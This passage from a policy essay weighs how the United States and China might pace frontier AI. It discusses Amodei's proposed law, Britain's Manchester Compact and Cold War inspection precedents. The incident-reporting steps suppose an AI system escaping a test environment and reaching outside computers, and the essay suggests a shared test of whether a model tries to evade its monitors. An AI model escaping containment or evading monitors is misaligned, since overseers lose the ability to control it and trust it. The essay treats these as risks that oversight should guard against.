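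R Street argues that AI has no measurable equivalent of a battleship's tonnage and that honest research looks the same as cheating. This is largely right about research but less convincing about training runs, which use chips and electricity that inspectors can measure. R Street therefore has a good case against signing a research ban now, but a weaker one against trying out inspections of data centers.

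R Street also complains that China sent diplomats without technical expertise to talks under Biden, and that the United States was making the same mistake by putting its Treasury in charge. Officials who negotiate tariffs can agree to open a hotline, but they will need engineers to decide which events should trigger its use.

### Amodei's plan and the American labs

The United States could also begin with its own companies. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown and suggested placing outside evaluators inside the labs. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

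Such a law would help with the sixth premise, because a government can't disclose what it doesn't know. If American officials had reliable information about American labs, they could decide how much of it to offer China. The waiting period would also give them time to warn another government before the new model started speeding up research.

If American labs waited 60 to 90 days twice a year and Chinese labs didn't, the Americans would lose four to six months a year, which is most or all of their lead by Scher and colleagues' estimate. The real loss would probably be smaller, since American labs could do other useful work while they waited and Chinese labs learn a good deal from American releases. Even so, the plan would be much easier to sustain if China joined.

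David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself, Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is fair, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers that a smaller competitor can't. But the waiting period would most restrict the developers with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and lawmakers could exempt small developers from most of the plan's other requirements. Sacks and the Chinese Foreign Ministry each think that whoever is calling for a slowdown wants to stay ahead.

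Leicht and Singer write that the companies would also need to agree on whether pacing means limiting capabilities or limiting the share of computing power that goes into new models. They would then need a way to check one another. Finally, the government would have to remove legal barriers to cooperation between competitors, turn the standard into law and promote it abroad. By September nearly 1,400 employees of frontier labs had signed a statement asking for the tools to do this, but Leicht noted that Trump had shown no interest and that some of the industry did not support the idea.

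### Britain's Manchester Compact

Other countries could try to start the process instead. On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would promote when it chairs the G20 in 2027. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the compact's aims. Burnham was responding to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the institute warned that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems.

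So far the Compact is a proposal that no other government has to follow. Governments could easily endorse human control, and they could report incidents without admitting foreign inspectors. Independent checks would require real access, so they are the part the G20 is most likely to weaken or drop as it looks for a text every member can accept. The United States is a member, and Stan (2026) writes in *'Rise to this moment'* that Trump rejects the idea of global AI rules.

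Britain might still be useful as a host. Its institute already tests frontier models, and two rivals might prefer to compare results in a third country. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker. But his UN speech pressing for global rules also came with an AI defense partnership with the United States. China would probably want a second host, such as Singapore, or at least to have its own staff present.

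### From incident reports to inspections

Small disclosures have sometimes grown into inspections. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to announce military exercises of more than 25,000 troops three weeks in advance. Inviting observers was optional. In Stockholm in 1986, they lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops and agreed to let one another inspect suspicious activity, with no right of refusal. In 1990, most of them signed a treaty limiting tanks and other conventional weapons. This precedent is encouraging for the sixth premise because the countries gave one another some visibility fifteen years before they agreed on the limits.

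Other disclosure agreements have stalled. In 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, countries adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which requires a state to warn others if radiation could cross its borders. Forty years later, the convention still gives nobody the right to inspect a reactor.

One likely reason for the difference is that neighbors can measure radiation for themselves, as Sweden did after Chernobyl. A government that feared a surprise attack couldn't tell a military exercise from an invasion without a closer look. An AI incident is more like the exercise, because if an American model broke into a Chinese network, Beijing would need evidence from inside the lab to know whether someone had ordered it. So an incident channel could create a demand for inspections that a warning alone wouldn't satisfy.

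The Helsinki process also had a schedule of follow-up conferences, which kept it going when relations were bad. It still took eleven years to reach compulsory inspections, and probably needed a new Soviet leader. AI governments would have to move much faster, perhaps in steps like these:

1. Each country reports within three days when an AI system escapes a test environment and reaches outside computers.
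2. It answers a fixed set of questions about which safeguards failed.
3. If the answers don't settle the matter, it shows the relevant logs to the other side's experts at a neutral site.
4. If the logs don't settle it either, those experts visit the lab.

Small steps limit the damage from bad faith. If one country stops cooperating after the second step, the other has lost little beyond having given a few embarrassing answers. But the country that reports honestly may look more dangerous than the one that reports nothing. The United States would probably report more at first, because its models are more capable and its labs already face public scrutiny. Requiring regular reports, even when nothing had happened, would at least mean that a government that preferred to stay silent had to either tell the truth or lie in writing.

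Shared tests could develop in the same way. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that the two countries begin by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing AI research. They could agree on a test of whether a model tries to evade its monitors, then each run it on their own models and compare the results. Later, each side's experts could watch the other's tests. Kyle Chan of Brookings also thinks cooperation could start with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder it. In November, the Safe AI Forum published a joint Chinese and Western paper on verification that could help the two countries design a trial.

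This path could plausibly lead to inspections of particular incidents, and perhaps of declared data centers. Access to research is a much bigger step. A government can share incident reports a little at a time, but it can't safely share a lab's code that way, because a single page might reveal the lab's best idea. Plan A requires that access before the limits are known, and the two presidents have announced nothing close to it.

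When the governments meet in Miami, they could still finish setting up the incident channel by naming its staff, defining an incident and setting a deadline for reports. They could also set a date in the spring for their experts to review one real case together, with access to the logs. None of this would need a treaty, and R Street could support most of it.
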